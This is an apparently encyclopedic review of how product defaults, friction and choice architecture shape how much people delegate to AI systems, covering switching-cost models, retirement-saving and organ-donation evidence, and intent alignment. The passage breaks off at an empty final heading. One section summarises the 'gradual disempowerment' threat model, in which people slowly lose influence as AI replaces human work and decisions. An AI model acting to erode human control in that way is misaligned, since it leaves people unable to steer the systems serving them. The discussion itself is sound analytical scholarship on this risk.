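# Defaults, Friction and Choice Architecture in Delegation to AI

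## What defaults, friction and delegation to AI are

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system do or decide something that a person otherwise would. It ranges from accepting a suggested phrase to letting software answer letters or buy goods without the user's prior approval. How much people delegate depends partly on what they want and how good the systems are. It also depends on how companies design the products: which features are on at first, how many steps it takes to turn them off, and whether the software needs the user's approval before it acts. Behavioural economists have studied such design details for decades, mostly in settings without AI, and their terms apply to AI with little change.

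### Choice architecture and its parts

Choice architecture is the way a product, form or shop presents options to people, including the defaults, the order, the prompts and the number of steps each option takes. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, call the person who designs this presentation a choice architect, and they put defaults first on their list of the architect's tools. A choice architect can influence people without intending to. For example, a switch on a settings page has to start either on or off, and its starting position will affect how many people end up with the feature.

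A default is what happens if the person does nothing. For example, an AI email assistant might read incoming mail and help to answer it. Under opt-in, the assistant is off until the user turns it on, while under opt-out it is on until the user turns it off. The classic studies of this contrast looked at workplace pensions and organ donation. A passive chooser is anyone who ends up with whichever option is the default, including people who never saw the setting, people who saw it and put it off, and people who did not care. The switching cost is the one-time effort of leaving the default.

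Friction is the time, steps or attention that an action requires, apart from its price. Turning off an assistant involves a little friction if it takes two clicks, and more if the user has to search through four menus. Some friction helps, such as a pause before a message goes to the whole company. Sludge is friction that makes it harder for people to do what is good for them, and the usual example is a long cancellation process.

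A nudge is a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without removing options or changing their prices much. Switching the email assistant on for everyone is a nudge if users can easily turn it off, but not if they have to send a letter to customer support to do so. A company can also set no default and make users pick a setting before they continue, a design known as active choice.

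A person's considered preference is what they would choose with attention, relevant information and no obstacle to switching. This is an idealisation that nobody observes directly, but it is hard to do without. Thaler and his co-authors want choice architecture to help people choose better "as judged by themselves", and that standard needs some account of what people would judge if they stopped to think.

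### Four degrees of delegation

The email assistant can take on more or less of the work of answering.

| Degree | What the assistant does | What the user must do for a reply to go out | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggesting | Offers a few short replies | Pick one or write another, then send | No reply goes out |
| Drafting | Writes a full reply in the message window | Edit it or leave it, then send | The draft stays unsent |
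| Sending after approval | Writes the reply and asks permission to send it | Approve | No reply goes out |
| Sending unless stopped | Writes the reply and sends it after a short delay | Nothing | The reply goes out |

The last column shows how delegation changes the default. If the user does nothing, no email goes out at any degree of delegation up to and including approval, but one goes out in the user's name once the assistant sends unless stopped. Moving from approval to automatic sending therefore reverses the default for every email. The degree of delegation the product is initially set to is also a default. A user who has never opened the settings page may be accepting both defaults.

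Engineers have graded automation like this for a long time. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents (AI systems that take actions as well as answer) by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea vehicles. To grade agents' autonomy, ARC adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which names five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. In the email example above, a user who receives suggestions is an operator, in charge throughout, and one whose mail goes out unless stopped is close to an observer. The levels in between match the example less closely, since the scale's approver is needed only in specified risky situations, while the email user approves every reply.

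Their most important claim is that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. They show this by taking one example agent, with the same model, tools and environment, and describing how it would handle the same request at different levels of autonomy. Even a very capable agent can be required to consult its user before each step. Because capability does not fix the degree of delegation, a default can set it. Somebody has to choose that degree, and often it is the company that ships the product.

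The degree of delegation shown on the settings page can also understate how much a person has handed over. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in managers' decisions, uses the economists Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and initiative. A system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can hold real authority even when a manager still signs off. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), on how people rely on AI advisers, separates consulting an adviser from authorising it to act, but notes earlier work in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote in emails even though they kept final approval.

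In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) define delegation more narrowly, as adopting an AI output into a consequential decision with little checking, comparison or thought. By this definition, a user who rewrites every draft has delegated nothing, while one who clicks "approve" forty times without reading has delegated a great deal. Approval data from coding agents are relevant to how common the second habit is. The broader definition is more useful for studying settings, because a setting changes what the system may do whether or not the user pays attention. But the narrower one is a good reminder that users can approve outputs without reviewing them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno also say that nobody yet has enough evidence to tell how widespread delegation in their sense is.

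There is some evidence that people have structured preferences about delegating to AI. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a study of agents in everyday life and work, judged separately how much work an AI should carry out and who should keep authority over consequential decisions. They also valued taking part in some activities for its own sake. The students in *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), who used a general-purpose agent, gave it wide latitude for advice and low-stakes work but wanted confirmation before irreversible actions that other people would see. They objected more to unauthorised action than to wrong output. A sent email is both irreversible and visible to others, so this evidence suggests that many users would care if a default switched them from approving emails to having them sent automatically.

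### What intent alignment covers

Whether an AI assistant is working for its user is a separate question from how much it does. The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined an AI as aligned with its operator H when it is "trying to do what H wants it to do". In a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, he used the more specific name intent alignment. The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not whether it succeeds. In Christiano's example, an AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get what the person wanted. Likewise, an email assistant that accepts a dinner invitation because its best estimate is that the user wants to go is intent-aligned, even if the user had meant to decline.

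Now suppose the assistant sends replies by default unless the user stops it. The user asks it to keep up with correspondence, and it does so accurately, in the right tone, with replies the user would have been happy to write. This is evidence of intent alignment, but it doesn't show whether the user wanted to stop reading replies before they went out, because that followed from the default setting and the user never considered it.

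*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) draws on posts by users of an agent called OpenClaw. It observes that giving an agent wide access by default is not a failure of any one run, so no record of a run will reveal it. Checking the assistant's emails one by one would miss the problem in the same way. The paper recommends a narrow default that users can widen, but acknowledges that its evidence does not show a narrower default would have prevented an incident.

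An AI can be intent-aligned whether its user wanted to hand over a decision or never considered doing so, so intent alignment does not distinguish the two cases. An aligned AI might find out how much its user wants to hand over, since Christiano says it would also try to do what its operator wants about clarifying preferences. It would decide whether to ask by weighing how important the decision is, how confident it is in its guess and how annoying the question would be. But Christiano allows that it could misjudge this and fail to ask when it should have. The company may also have fixed the degree of delegation before the assistant reads its first email, and the user may have no settled view to discover if nobody has ever raised the matter.

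### Getting what one asks for and losing influence

Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, make the stronger claim that systems that serve human intent will tend to reduce human agency. People form intentions in a world that contains the AI, and its recommendations influence what they want next. Most alignment work, they argue, treats intent as a fixed input from outside the system. But a system rewarded for satisfying intentions does well if those intentions become simpler and easier to predict. People may not notice this happening, because feeling in control is a poor guide to actual control.

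By agency they mean the future availability of goals that are worth having and that the person can reach. Formally, a person's agency at time t is

F_t = Σ f(g_i,t)

where f scores each goal g_i for its contribution to long-term well-being and for the person's capacity to achieve it. An action changes those scores. To stop a large gain on one goal from excusing the loss of another, they weight the new scores:

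K′(F_t, a) = Σ U_i(a) · f(g_i,t+1)

Here U_i is 1 if goal i keeps or gains value under action a, and a separate weight ζ_i if it loses value. An AI system would then have to maximise a term like this in addition to the user's intent. As written, the weight works only for partial losses. Suppose a person has two goals worth 5 each, and an action raises one to 12 and drops the other to 0. The total rises from 10 to 12 whatever ζ is, because ζ is multiplied by 0. The weight was meant to discourage this trade, so the formula is better read as a sketch of the idea than as a finished measure.

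In their simulations, a person chooses repeatedly among four actions that are equally rewarding in the long run. When the value of each action drifts at random, the person keeps using all four over 10,000 steps. The researchers then add an AI adviser that recommends whichever action looks most valuable and raises the value of that action. The increase is only 1/200 the size of the random drift, but the person ends up choosing a single action almost all the time. An adviser that knows only the person's starting values also narrows the choices, but less. A hard limit on how far the adviser may shift any value largely preserves the variety of choices.

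The result shows that a small push in a consistent direction can outweigh much larger random ones. It does not show how strong the push is in real life, or whether it exists, because the study is a simulation with no human subjects. The simulation assumes that recommending an option makes it more valuable to the person, so the narrowing is not very surprising. The paper's stated concern is superhuman AI, so applying the argument to an email assistant is an extension. For example, an assistant that has seen its user turn down most speaking invitations might draft refusals, which could make refusing even more common. A default can have an effect without any change in the user's values, because it determines how much the assistant does if the user never considers whether the setting fits those values.

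*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the concern to whole societies, with the hypothesis that people could gradually lose influence over society as AI replaces human work and decisions, without any sudden takeover. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states now serve human interests tolerably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxing their citizens and so have less need to listen to them. It also argues that losing influence over one system weakens people's influence over others, as when economic power buys political influence.

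In this account, the drift does not require any AI to seek power. It can happen as people and institutions follow local incentives, even while each AI system successfully pursues the goals it was given. Kulveit and colleagues therefore hold that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient. Their paper argues from incentives and historical analogy rather than measurement, and the main cause it proposes is competition, in which firms that keep humans closely involved lose to firms that do not. Defaults are at most a contributing cause. If competition would push people to hand over their correspondence anyway, a default changes when they do so and perhaps little else. If many people would otherwise have kept handling it themselves, defaults could lead them to delegate more than they would have chosen to.

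### The question, and the case for thinking defaults matter little

The question is how far product defaults and friction, rather than considered preference, determine how much people delegate to AI. Part of this can be tested by comparing users who are given different defaults. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of every 100 users have automatic sending on when it is on by default, and 30 of every 100 when it is off by default. If the two groups are alike, and nobody picks a setting just to defy the default, then the default determines the outcome for 50 of every 100 users. This comparison measures how many people the default moved, but not which setting they would have wanted on reflection.

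People may delegate to AI because the system is good and saves them effort, and defaults may have little to do with it. Someone who sends forty routine emails a day and has found the AI's drafts reliable for months might well choose automatic sending even after careful thought. An opt-out default would only make the switch happen sooner. Leaving a sensible default alone can also be a reasonable use of limited attention. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno worry about delegation, but they grant that AI advice can widen access to expertise, improve poor decisions and help people who cannot afford a professional.

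Some evidence suggests that how much people delegate to AI also depends heavily on the person. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) had 73 undergraduates carry out sixteen tasks in a web application, such as creating posts and deleting users. They had one group work by hand, let a second also use an AI assistant as they liked, and told a third to rely on the assistant as much as possible. Individual differences accounted for about half of the variance in assistant use. A default would have to work on people who already differ widely in how much they like to delegate.

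Still, other causes could account for the other half of the variance, and the study varied an instruction, which people notice, whereas a default can affect people who don't notice it. The assistant reduced clicking, scrolling and page changes but did not make the work significantly faster, so saved effort seems a better explanation for delegating than saved time, and effort is what friction adds or removes. The students also did not systematically avoid delegating riskier operations, such as deletion, which seems at odds with the wish for confirmation that students expressed in *Assistant or Actor?*. This may be because deleting something in a test application does no harm, or because people relax their stated limits when delegating is easy.

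Following users over time would help to separate the two views. If a default only speeds up what people would choose anyway, users who start with automatic sending on and users who start with it off should use it at similar rates once both groups have had a few months to learn what the assistant does. A lasting gap would be evidence against that view, but not conclusive evidence, because indifferent people also keep whatever setting they are given, and the default leaves them no worse off.

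## Why people stay with a default

A user might keep a product's default setting for at least six reasons. Changing it takes effort, which alone can produce a default effect. The user may also put off the change or never notice the setting. Working out which option is better can be hard. The user may also take the default as advice, or treat it as a baseline from which any change feels like a loss.

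### The switching-cost model

Suppose a person gains v from delegating a task to an AI system, where v is negative if they would rather keep the task, and changing the default has a switching cost of k. Under opt-in, the person delegates only if the gain exceeds the switching cost (v > k). Under opt-out, they turn delegation off only if the loss from delegating exceeds the switching cost, so they delegate if v > −k.

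If v is spread evenly from −10 to 10 across users, half of them would be better off delegating. With k = 4, 30% of users delegate under opt-in and 70% under opt-out. With k = 1, the shares are 45% and 55%. For k up to 10, the gap is k/10, so it disappears when switching takes no effort (k = 0).

The default decides the outcome only for people with v between −k and k. None of them loses more than k by staying, since anyone with more at stake would switch. How strongly people feel matters as much as the switching cost. If nobody cared much and v ran only from −2 to 2, then with k = 1 an option would get 25% of users when it wasn't the default and 75% when it was. If half the users had a v of −8 and the other half 8, the default would have no effect even with k = 4.

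People should have less reason to stay with a default when changing it takes fewer steps. In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) removed nearly all the effort of switching for 949 employees of Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. They randomly set each employee's contribution to a new savings account at 0% or 5% of salary. To change the rate, an employee only had to tell the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message. Two months later, employees who started at 5% were still 40 percentage points more likely to be contributing than those who started at 0%. To raise participation by about as much, Roshan would have had to add 50% to employees' contributions.

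A large default effect can persist even when the steps needed to switch take very little effort. The experiment did not include a version with a difficult procedure, so it doesn't show that extra steps are harmless.

### Delay and inattention

A small switching cost can keep people at a default for a long time if they keep postponing the change. Blumenstock and colleagues use a model from the economists O'Donoghue and Rabin, in which people multiply all future costs and benefits by a factor β. People with β below 1 are present-biased. Suppose β is 0.7, and switching costs 4 on the day and brings a later benefit of 10. Switching today is worth 0.7 × 10 − 4 = 3. If waiting a week hardly reduces the benefit, switching next week looks better, at 0.7 × (10 − 4) = 4.2. Next week the person faces the same comparison. Someone who doesn't foresee this may never switch, and can lose much more than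 the switching cost.

Setting a deadline or requiring an active choice should weaken the effect of delay. At Roshan, employees at the tenth percentile of β (the more present-biased) were 9 percentage points more likely to be at their default after two months than those at the ninetieth. But present bias wasn't randomly assigned, so this is only a correlation.

The researchers varied the opportunity for delay directly by offering employees a financial consultation and randomly choosing whether it would take place immediately or a week later. Acceptance was 73% for the immediate offer and 79% for the later one, a difference that could be due to chance. The week's delay raised acceptance by about 18 percentage points more among present-biased employees than among the others. That estimate fell to 12 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers allowed the effect of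 delay to vary with other characteristics, such as salary and education. The evidence that people stay with a default because they put off the decision is therefore suggestive, but not very strong.

Inattention is different because a person who doesn't know about a setting never compares v with k. If inattention is what keeps people at the default, reminders should lead them to switch. Blumenstock and colleagues sent a random group of employees a text message with their current contribution rate and the number to call to change it. Only 6 of 224 recipients (2.7%) switched. This makes inattention an unlikely main cause at Roshan, where employees had attended training sessions and received a message about their savings every payday. It is much weaker evidence about people who have never heard of the setting, such as users of an app that turned on an AI feature in an update.

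### The effort of deciding

People may keep a default because they don't know which option is better, even if they have noticed the setting and have time to change it. Doing some of the thinking for them should make this less of an obstacle. The consultation at Roshan was designed to do that, but only 54 of the 469 employees assigned to receive the offer (11.5%) changed their rate. Of those 54, 47 had asked for help calculating what they would save at different rates. Employees chose whether to ask for this help, so those who did may already have been more inclined to switch.

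Ortmann, Ryvkin and colleagues (2021), in *Defaults with Misaligned Incentives*, isolated the effort of deciding more cleanly. In their experiment, 202 students made twelve insurance choices each, with only partial information about the risks. They could insure against up to four kinds of loss, and the default was either no insurance or full insurance. Students who worked at their own pace insured 2.07 kinds of loss on average when the default was none, and 2.57 when it was full. The researchers made other students stay on each screen for 45 seconds, so that accepting the default quickly no longer saved time. Those students insured 2.33 kinds of loss when the default was none and 2.26 when it was full, which is not a significant difference.

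The timer didn't change how useful the default was as advice or as a baseline, so some students had probably been accepting it to save time and thought. At their own pace, they spent only about 16 seconds on each choice. The stakes were small, though, and a compulsory wait would annoy most people who use software for work. An email assistant could instead list the replies it would have sent last week without asking, which might make deciding easier with less annoyance.

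People sometimes leave a default even when the decision is hard. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2020), in *Rethinking Nudge*, call it "uninformed opt-out" when people do this without learning much about the alternatives. About 60% of employees left retirement plans' traditional default of no contribution, and a similar share left the common default of 3%. They argue that much of this switching was uninformed, because a good decision would have required people to project their lifetime income and future needs. They call such defaults "slippery", whereas defaults are usually described as "sticky".

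The switching-cost model assumes that people know their own v, but in practice they act on a guess. Someone with no clear hunch will probably keep the default, while someone with a strong hunch against it will leave if the setting is easy to change, whether or not the hunch is right. A user who has read an alarming story about AI might turn off an email assistant without finding out what it does. So high opt-out rates don't show that people have the setting that suits them.

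### The default as advice and as a baseline

An unsure user might infer that the company chose the default because it works for most people. This can be sensible, although a default is less useful as advice when the company profits from one of the options. Telling people that the default is arbitrary should make them less likely to keep it for this reason. Roshan's employees knew that a lottery had set their starting rate, and only 6 of 472 actively chose the 5% rate. Most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Implied advice therefore contributed little or nothing to the 40-point effect.

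Advice may still matter in other settings. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) cites a 2017 study by Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers in which defaults were less effective when people did not trust whoever designed the choice.

People can stay with a default even when switching takes no effort, because the default can act as a reference point and people tend to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that automatic sending saves a user time worth 6 but takes away control worth 5, and that losses count double. If the feature starts off, turning it on is worth 6 − 2 × 5 = −4, so the user leaves it off. If it starts on, turning it off is worth 5 − 2 × 6 = −7, so the same user leaves it on.

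In an experiment by Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel (2010), which Jachimowicz and colleagues also describe, arbitrarily labelling a policy option as the status quo was enough to make it more attractive. The effect should be weaker when people see the options side by side with neither marked as the current one, or when they have experience of both.

The switching-cost model gives each person a single v, whatever the default, so it leaves this out, along with the possibility that living with a default changes v. After six months, Roshan ended the matching payments and the researchers asked all employees to decide afresh whether to keep saving. About 50% of those who had started at 5% chose to continue, compared with 40% of those who had started at zero. Blumenstock and colleagues think this is partly because people who had saved by default discovered they could afford to. A default can therefore influence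 a later choice that has no default, in this case perhaps through useful experience.

### How large default effects are

Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets that compared opt-in with opt-out, covering 73,675 participants. On average, the default moved choices by 0.68 standard deviations (d = 0.68). In studies of yes-or-no choices, opt-out raised uptake of the option by an average of 27 percentage points. The switching-cost model, with v spread from −10 to 10, would give that gap at k = 2.7, but so would many other combinations of costs and preferences.

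The results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 results, 46 were positive and statistically significant, ten were not significant, and two were significant and negative. Sampling error accounted for only about 2% of the variation. Defaults had larger effects on consumer choices and probably smaller ones on environmental choices, perhaps because people hold their consumer preferences less firmly. Effects were also larger in studies where trained raters judged that people would see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo.

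Jachimowicz and colleagues found that raters' scores for how hard it was to change a default did not predict the size of its effect. This seems to conflict with the switching-cost model and with Ortmann and colleagues' experiment. But the scores were rough, and few of the studies deliberately varied the effort of switching, so Jachimowicz and colleagues warn against reading much into the lack of a correlation.

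Publication bias could make all these averages too high, since studies that find an effect are more likely to be published. Jachimowicz and colleagues tested for this bias and found that, if anything, large effects were missing from the literature, but their tests are unreliable when results vary this much between studies.

Researchers have disagreed more sharply about nudges in general. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens and colleagues, 2022) pooled 447 effects and reported an average of d = 0.43, with moderate publication bias. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the data with a method that averages over several models of the bias, and the estimate fell to 0.04. For "structure" nudges, which include defaults, it fell from 0.58 to 0.12, or to 0.23 when the reanalysis used only the most precise estimate from each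 study. The 0.12 and 0.23 estimates both have wide margins of error, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence on structure nudges undecided. They found much stronger evidence against an average effect for nudges that only provide information.

Their correction has critics too. Replication Index's blog post *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (September 2026) points out that 91% of the published estimates are positive. The models produce an average near zero by assuming that true effects are spread symmetrically, which implies that many negative results were never published. The data would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects, a few had large ones and hardly any backfired. The post's own estimate, for positive results only, is d = 0.37, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 0.60. Leaving out the negative results makes a positive average almost inevitable, so this figure is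 a poor forecast for a new nudge. But the post's criticism of the symmetry assumption is sound, and both sides accept that effects vary widely.

The evidence for default effects is stronger than the evidence for nudges in general, because randomised experiments such as the one at Roshan have found effects too large to be explained by selective publication. The 27-point average may still be too high, and it is a weak guide to any particular AI feature. It makes more sense to ask which causes of staying with a default are present in that feature.

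### Which causes should be strong in AI settings

Many AI settings involve unfamiliar choices. Someone who has never used an assistant that sends email by itself has little basis for estimating v, so the effort of deciding should be a strong reason to stay with the default, and the default should carry more weight as advice. When a setting is deep in a menu, people are also less likely to notice it, and changing it takes more effort. Delay should matter most when the harm from a poor setting is gradual or uncertain, as with an assistant that has access to more files than it needs, because fixing the setting doesn't seem urgent on any particular day.

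These causes should be weaker for settings that people meet many times a day. Users can't easily overlook these settings and soon learn what they are like to use. The benefit of changing them also adds up quickly. Suppose it takes 40 emails for the benefit of a different setting to make up for the effort of changing it. At 40 emails a day, that takes one day. If the setting affects one email a month, it takes more than three years.

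This holds only if the user can change the default once and have the change last. If they have to reject the AI's draft for every email, even a small effort each time can outweigh the gain of 0.1, so the default could remain strong however often they encounter it.

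## What pension and organ-donation defaults changed

Automatic enrolment in workplace pensions and presumed consent to organ donation are the two best-known examples of powerful defaults. Both greatly changed who was recorded as a pension plan member or consenting donor, but they had much smaller effects on how much people saved and how many donated organs. AI settings involve the same distinction between recorded status (whether a feature is on) and outcome (how much the system then does in the person's place).

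### Automatic enrolment and participation

In an American 401(k) plan, employees put part of their salary into a retirement account, and many employers add a matching contribution. Employees traditionally had to sign up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer enrols them at a set contribution rate unless they opt out. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied a large company that made this change. Participation among employees with 3 to 15 months at the company rose from 37% to 86%, according to *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, including Madrian, 2024), a summary of 25 years of research.

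Nearly two-thirds of the automatically enrolled employees had kept both the default contribution rate and the default investment fund, a combination few earlier employees had picked. The default rate also affected how much people saved. At another company, 28% of employees contributed 3% of their pay when that was the default, but only 4% did after the company raised the default to 6%.

A low default contribution rate can hold back people who would have saved more without it. In a passage that Econlib's *nudge and stuck* (2011) quotes, Madrian and Shea cited simulations from an earlier version of their paper to warn that automatic enrolment, despite raising participation, might lower total savings within a few years compared with a plan that employees had to join themselves.

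The gap in participation also narrows with time. At other large employers, automatic enrolment raised participation by 50 to 67 percentage points after six months, but by only 31 to 34 points after three years. Many employees who hadn't joined had no objection to saving but were slow to act. One employer made new staff choose a contribution rate by a deadline, then switched to opt-in. Participation after three months was 28 points higher under the deadline, and opt-in took two and a half years to reach the same level. At two other employers, a simple form with a preselected rate and fund led 10% to 20% more of the non-participants to enrol within three months.

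### Why savings rose by less

*Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) measured the longer-term effect of these policies on savings at nine firms that introduced them between 2005 and 2011. Four firms introduced automatic enrolment, two added automatic escalation to existing automatic enrolment, and three introduced both at once. Under automatic escalation, an employee's contribution rate rises by one percentage point of income each year, up to a cap, unless the employee opts out. The policies applied only to new employees, so the researchers compared 62,430 people hired in the year after each policy began with 55,937 hired in the year before.

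For each employee, they calculated the balance that remained after the person left the firm, including employer contributions and assuming a 5% annual return. They then converted it into the constant contribution rate that would have produced the same balance, so that someone who stayed for eight months could be compared with someone who stayed for eight years. The method assumes that people who leave will behave the same way in later jobs with similar plans.

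A simple projection from the first year suggested that the policies raised savings by an average of 2.6% of income, but the full calculation gave 0.6%, which is 77% lower. For the four firms that introduced only automatic enrolment, Beshears and colleagues show how the estimate shrank as they took more factors into account.

| What the calculation includes | Estimated rise in savings (% of income) |
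|---|---|
| First year of employment, projected forward | 2.2 |
| Five years of actual contribution rates | 1.8 |
| Employer contributions lost by leaving early | 1.5 |
| Withdrawals on leaving | 0.6 |

The gap in contributions narrowed partly because employees who had not been enrolled automatically raised theirs faster than those who had. At the firm with the highest enrolment default, 5% of pay, the gap in total contributions fell from 2.3% of income at the opt-out deadline to 0.6% by the end of the first year. Employees were also less passive than in most models of default effects. At the firms with automatic enrolment alone, about half of those still employed after five years had changed their contribution rate at least twice since their fourth month.

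Escalation had less effect than expected because many employees did not accept the increases. In a larger group of 21 firms, only 43% of employees had the scheduled increase on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third. Some of the others had no increase because they were already contributing at or above the cap. But even among employees below the cap, only 31% accepted the first increase at the two firms that added escalation to an existing plan. Most of those who accepted would probably have raised their contributions at a similar pace anyway. Acceptance was higher, at 60% to 63%, in plans run by the investment company Vanguard. Using Vanguard's rates raised the estimated effect of escalation on its own from 0.2% to 0.9% of income, still well below early projections.

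People also change jobs, and between 43% and 90% of new employees at the nine firms had left within five years. At one firm, about a fifth left before they could be automatically enrolled. Many others left before they were entitled to keep all of their employer's contributions, which took several years at most of the firms. Employees who moved to another firm with automatic escalation would start again at that firm's lowest contribution rate.

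Withdrawals made the biggest difference. On average, departing employees took 42% of their balances in cash. The share was about 9 percentage points higher among those hired under the automatic policies, mainly because more of them had small balances. When an account held less than $1,000, the law let the employer close it and send a cheque unless the employee gave instructions to move the money to another retirement account. Someone earning $30,000 who was enrolled by default at 2% of pay would have had about $600 after a year, leaving aside any employer match. If they then left without giving instructions, the employer could by default pay that money out to them.

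Choi and colleagues describe work by the economist Choukhmane that reached a similar conclusion with different methods. In 46 plans, he estimated that automatic enrolment stopped adding to the total contributions of people who stayed at the firm after their first year, because those who had not been enrolled automatically had raised their rates. People whose last employer had enrolled them automatically were also less likely to join their next employer's plan if they had to sign up for it. His model of lifetime saving implies that automatic enrolment raises average retirement savings only slightly. In the model, a switching cost of $250 is enough to keep people at the default for a time, given that they change jobs often and must wait two years before the employer's matching contributions are fully theirs.

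This contrasts with the experiment at Roshan, where saving by default made employees more likely to keep saving later. Roshan's employees stayed with the same employer and had to make a choice, whereas Choukhmane's finding concerns people who moved to a new employer and could leave its default in place. If many people's next employer uses opt-in, even 0.6% may be too high.

Automatic enrolment can also increase borrowing. The British government randomly assigned small employers dates for introducing it, and Beshears and colleagues used those dates to estimate its effect on debt. Each month of exposure added £32 to £38 to an employee's pension and £7 to their unsecured debt, so new borrowing offset about a fifth of the extra saving.

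Choi and colleagues' sample was small, and the firms did not assign employees to the policies at random. Employees hired before and after the policies began sometimes differed in age and pay, which the researchers adjusted for. Still, an average rise in saving of 0.6% of income is worth having. At the four firms with automatic enrolment alone, the rise equalled 19% of what earlier employees had saved. The policy also cut the share of people at those firms who saved nothing by 25 percentage points before counting losses when employees left, and by 12 points after counting them. These figures don't show whether employees were better off, since someone between jobs may have good reason to withdraw the money.

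### Consent to organ donation

Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, compared organ-donation consent rates in 11 European countries. In opt-out countries, people count as having agreed to donate their organs after death unless they object, a policy researchers call presumed consent. Consent rates averaged about 15% in the opt-in countries and 98% in the opt-out countries. The highest rate in an opt-in country was 27.5%, and the lowest in an opt-out country was 85.9%.

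The opt-in figure is the share of people who said yes, while the opt-out figure is the share who did not say no, so someone who had never thought about donation would count as a non-donor in Germany and a donor in Austria. Johnson and Goldstein also ran an online experiment in which 161 people imagined moving to a new state. Of those who would have to opt in, 42% agreed to be donors, compared with 82% of those who would have to opt out and 79% of those who had to choose. This is good evidence that the default affects what people agree to, at least when the decision is hypothetical. It also suggests that the opt-in default moved people further from what they would choose when asked than the opt-out default did.

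Many people have since read the consent figures as donation figures. Collins's blog post *Does presuming you can take a person's organs save lives?* quotes the behavioural economist Dan Ariely describing them as the percentage of people willing to donate, and as showing very different levels of donation. Johnson and Goldstein's follow-up paper, *Defaults and Donation Decisions* (2004), used the more careful phrase "apparent agreement". They estimated that donation rates across 17 countries were about 16% higher under opt-out, a far smaller difference than the one in consent, after adjusting for factors such as health care infrastructure and public attitudes.

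### Donations after countries changed the default

In *Does changing defaults save lives?*, Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2019) reviewed the evidence on consent, donation and transplants separately. They found 14 studies that compared countries with different policies, and on average donation rates were about 30% higher under opt-out. The difference varied widely, and a few studies found no reliable difference. Many of the 14 studies adjusted for wealth, health spending or deaths suitable for donation, but countries with opt-out laws may still differ in ways that researchers can't measure, such as how well their hospitals identify donors.

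Studies that follow a country before and after a change of law avoid some of these problems. Most such studies in the review found that donations rose after a switch to opt-out. One found a 119% increase at an Austrian transplant centre, and another found a 565% increase in kidney donations in Singapore. But both had small samples and did not adjust for other changes over the same period, such as better transplant services. In Chile, donation fell 29% over the first two years after the switch.

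In *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates*, Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues (2024) accounted for the underlying trend in Argentina, Chile, Sweden, Uruguay and Wales, which had all switched to opt-out and had enough data from before and after. In their model, the odds that a person would become a deceased donor rose by about 2.7% a year regardless of the policy. Over ten years, that trend alone would raise the odds by about 30%, which someone simply comparing rates before and after the switch could mistake for an effect of the law.

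After allowing for the trend and the pandemic, the researchers found no increase from the switch to opt-out. Their central estimate was a 1.7% fall in the odds of donation, with a 95% credible interval from a 6.6% fall to a 3.5% rise. This is strong evidence against a 30% increase in these countries. But they could include only five of the 39 countries with opt-out laws, mainly because most of the others had switched before good records began.

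In *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025) compared six countries that switched to opt-out between 2005 and 2021 with 18 that kept opt-in throughout. They used trends in the 18 to estimate how donor numbers in the six would have developed without the switch. The six had 1.21 more deceased donors per million people a year than estimated, an increase of about 7% that was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 19%, so a useful increase remains possible. Results differed a lot between countries, with increases of about five donors per million in Argentina and Wales and a fall of about three in England.

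They also found that the annual rate of living donors, who give a kidney or part of their liver, fell by 4.59 per million people, or 29%. The drop was statistically significant, and the estimate was negative in all six countries. In the researchers' surveys and experiments, people who read about an opt-out system with many registered donors tended to think the organ supply was closer to sufficient. They were also less willing to donate to friends or strangers while alive, though just as willing to donate to close family.

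The fall in living donors deserves some caution. The three countries where it was individually significant (England, the Netherlands and Scotland) all switched in 2020 or 2021, when the pandemic was disrupting transplants. The researchers repeated the analysis without the years from 2020 on and found an effect in the same direction. But this removed all the data from those three countries after they switched, and the separate estimates for the other three are all compatible with no change.

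The proposed explanation also seems unable to account for the whole fall. Güntürkün and colleagues report that altruistic donations made up about 10% of living kidney donations in the United Kingdom and 7% in the United States. If that count includes donations to friends, losing all of them would cut living donation by far less than 29%. The evidence justifies looking for side effects on living donation, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

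### Why consent and donation come apart

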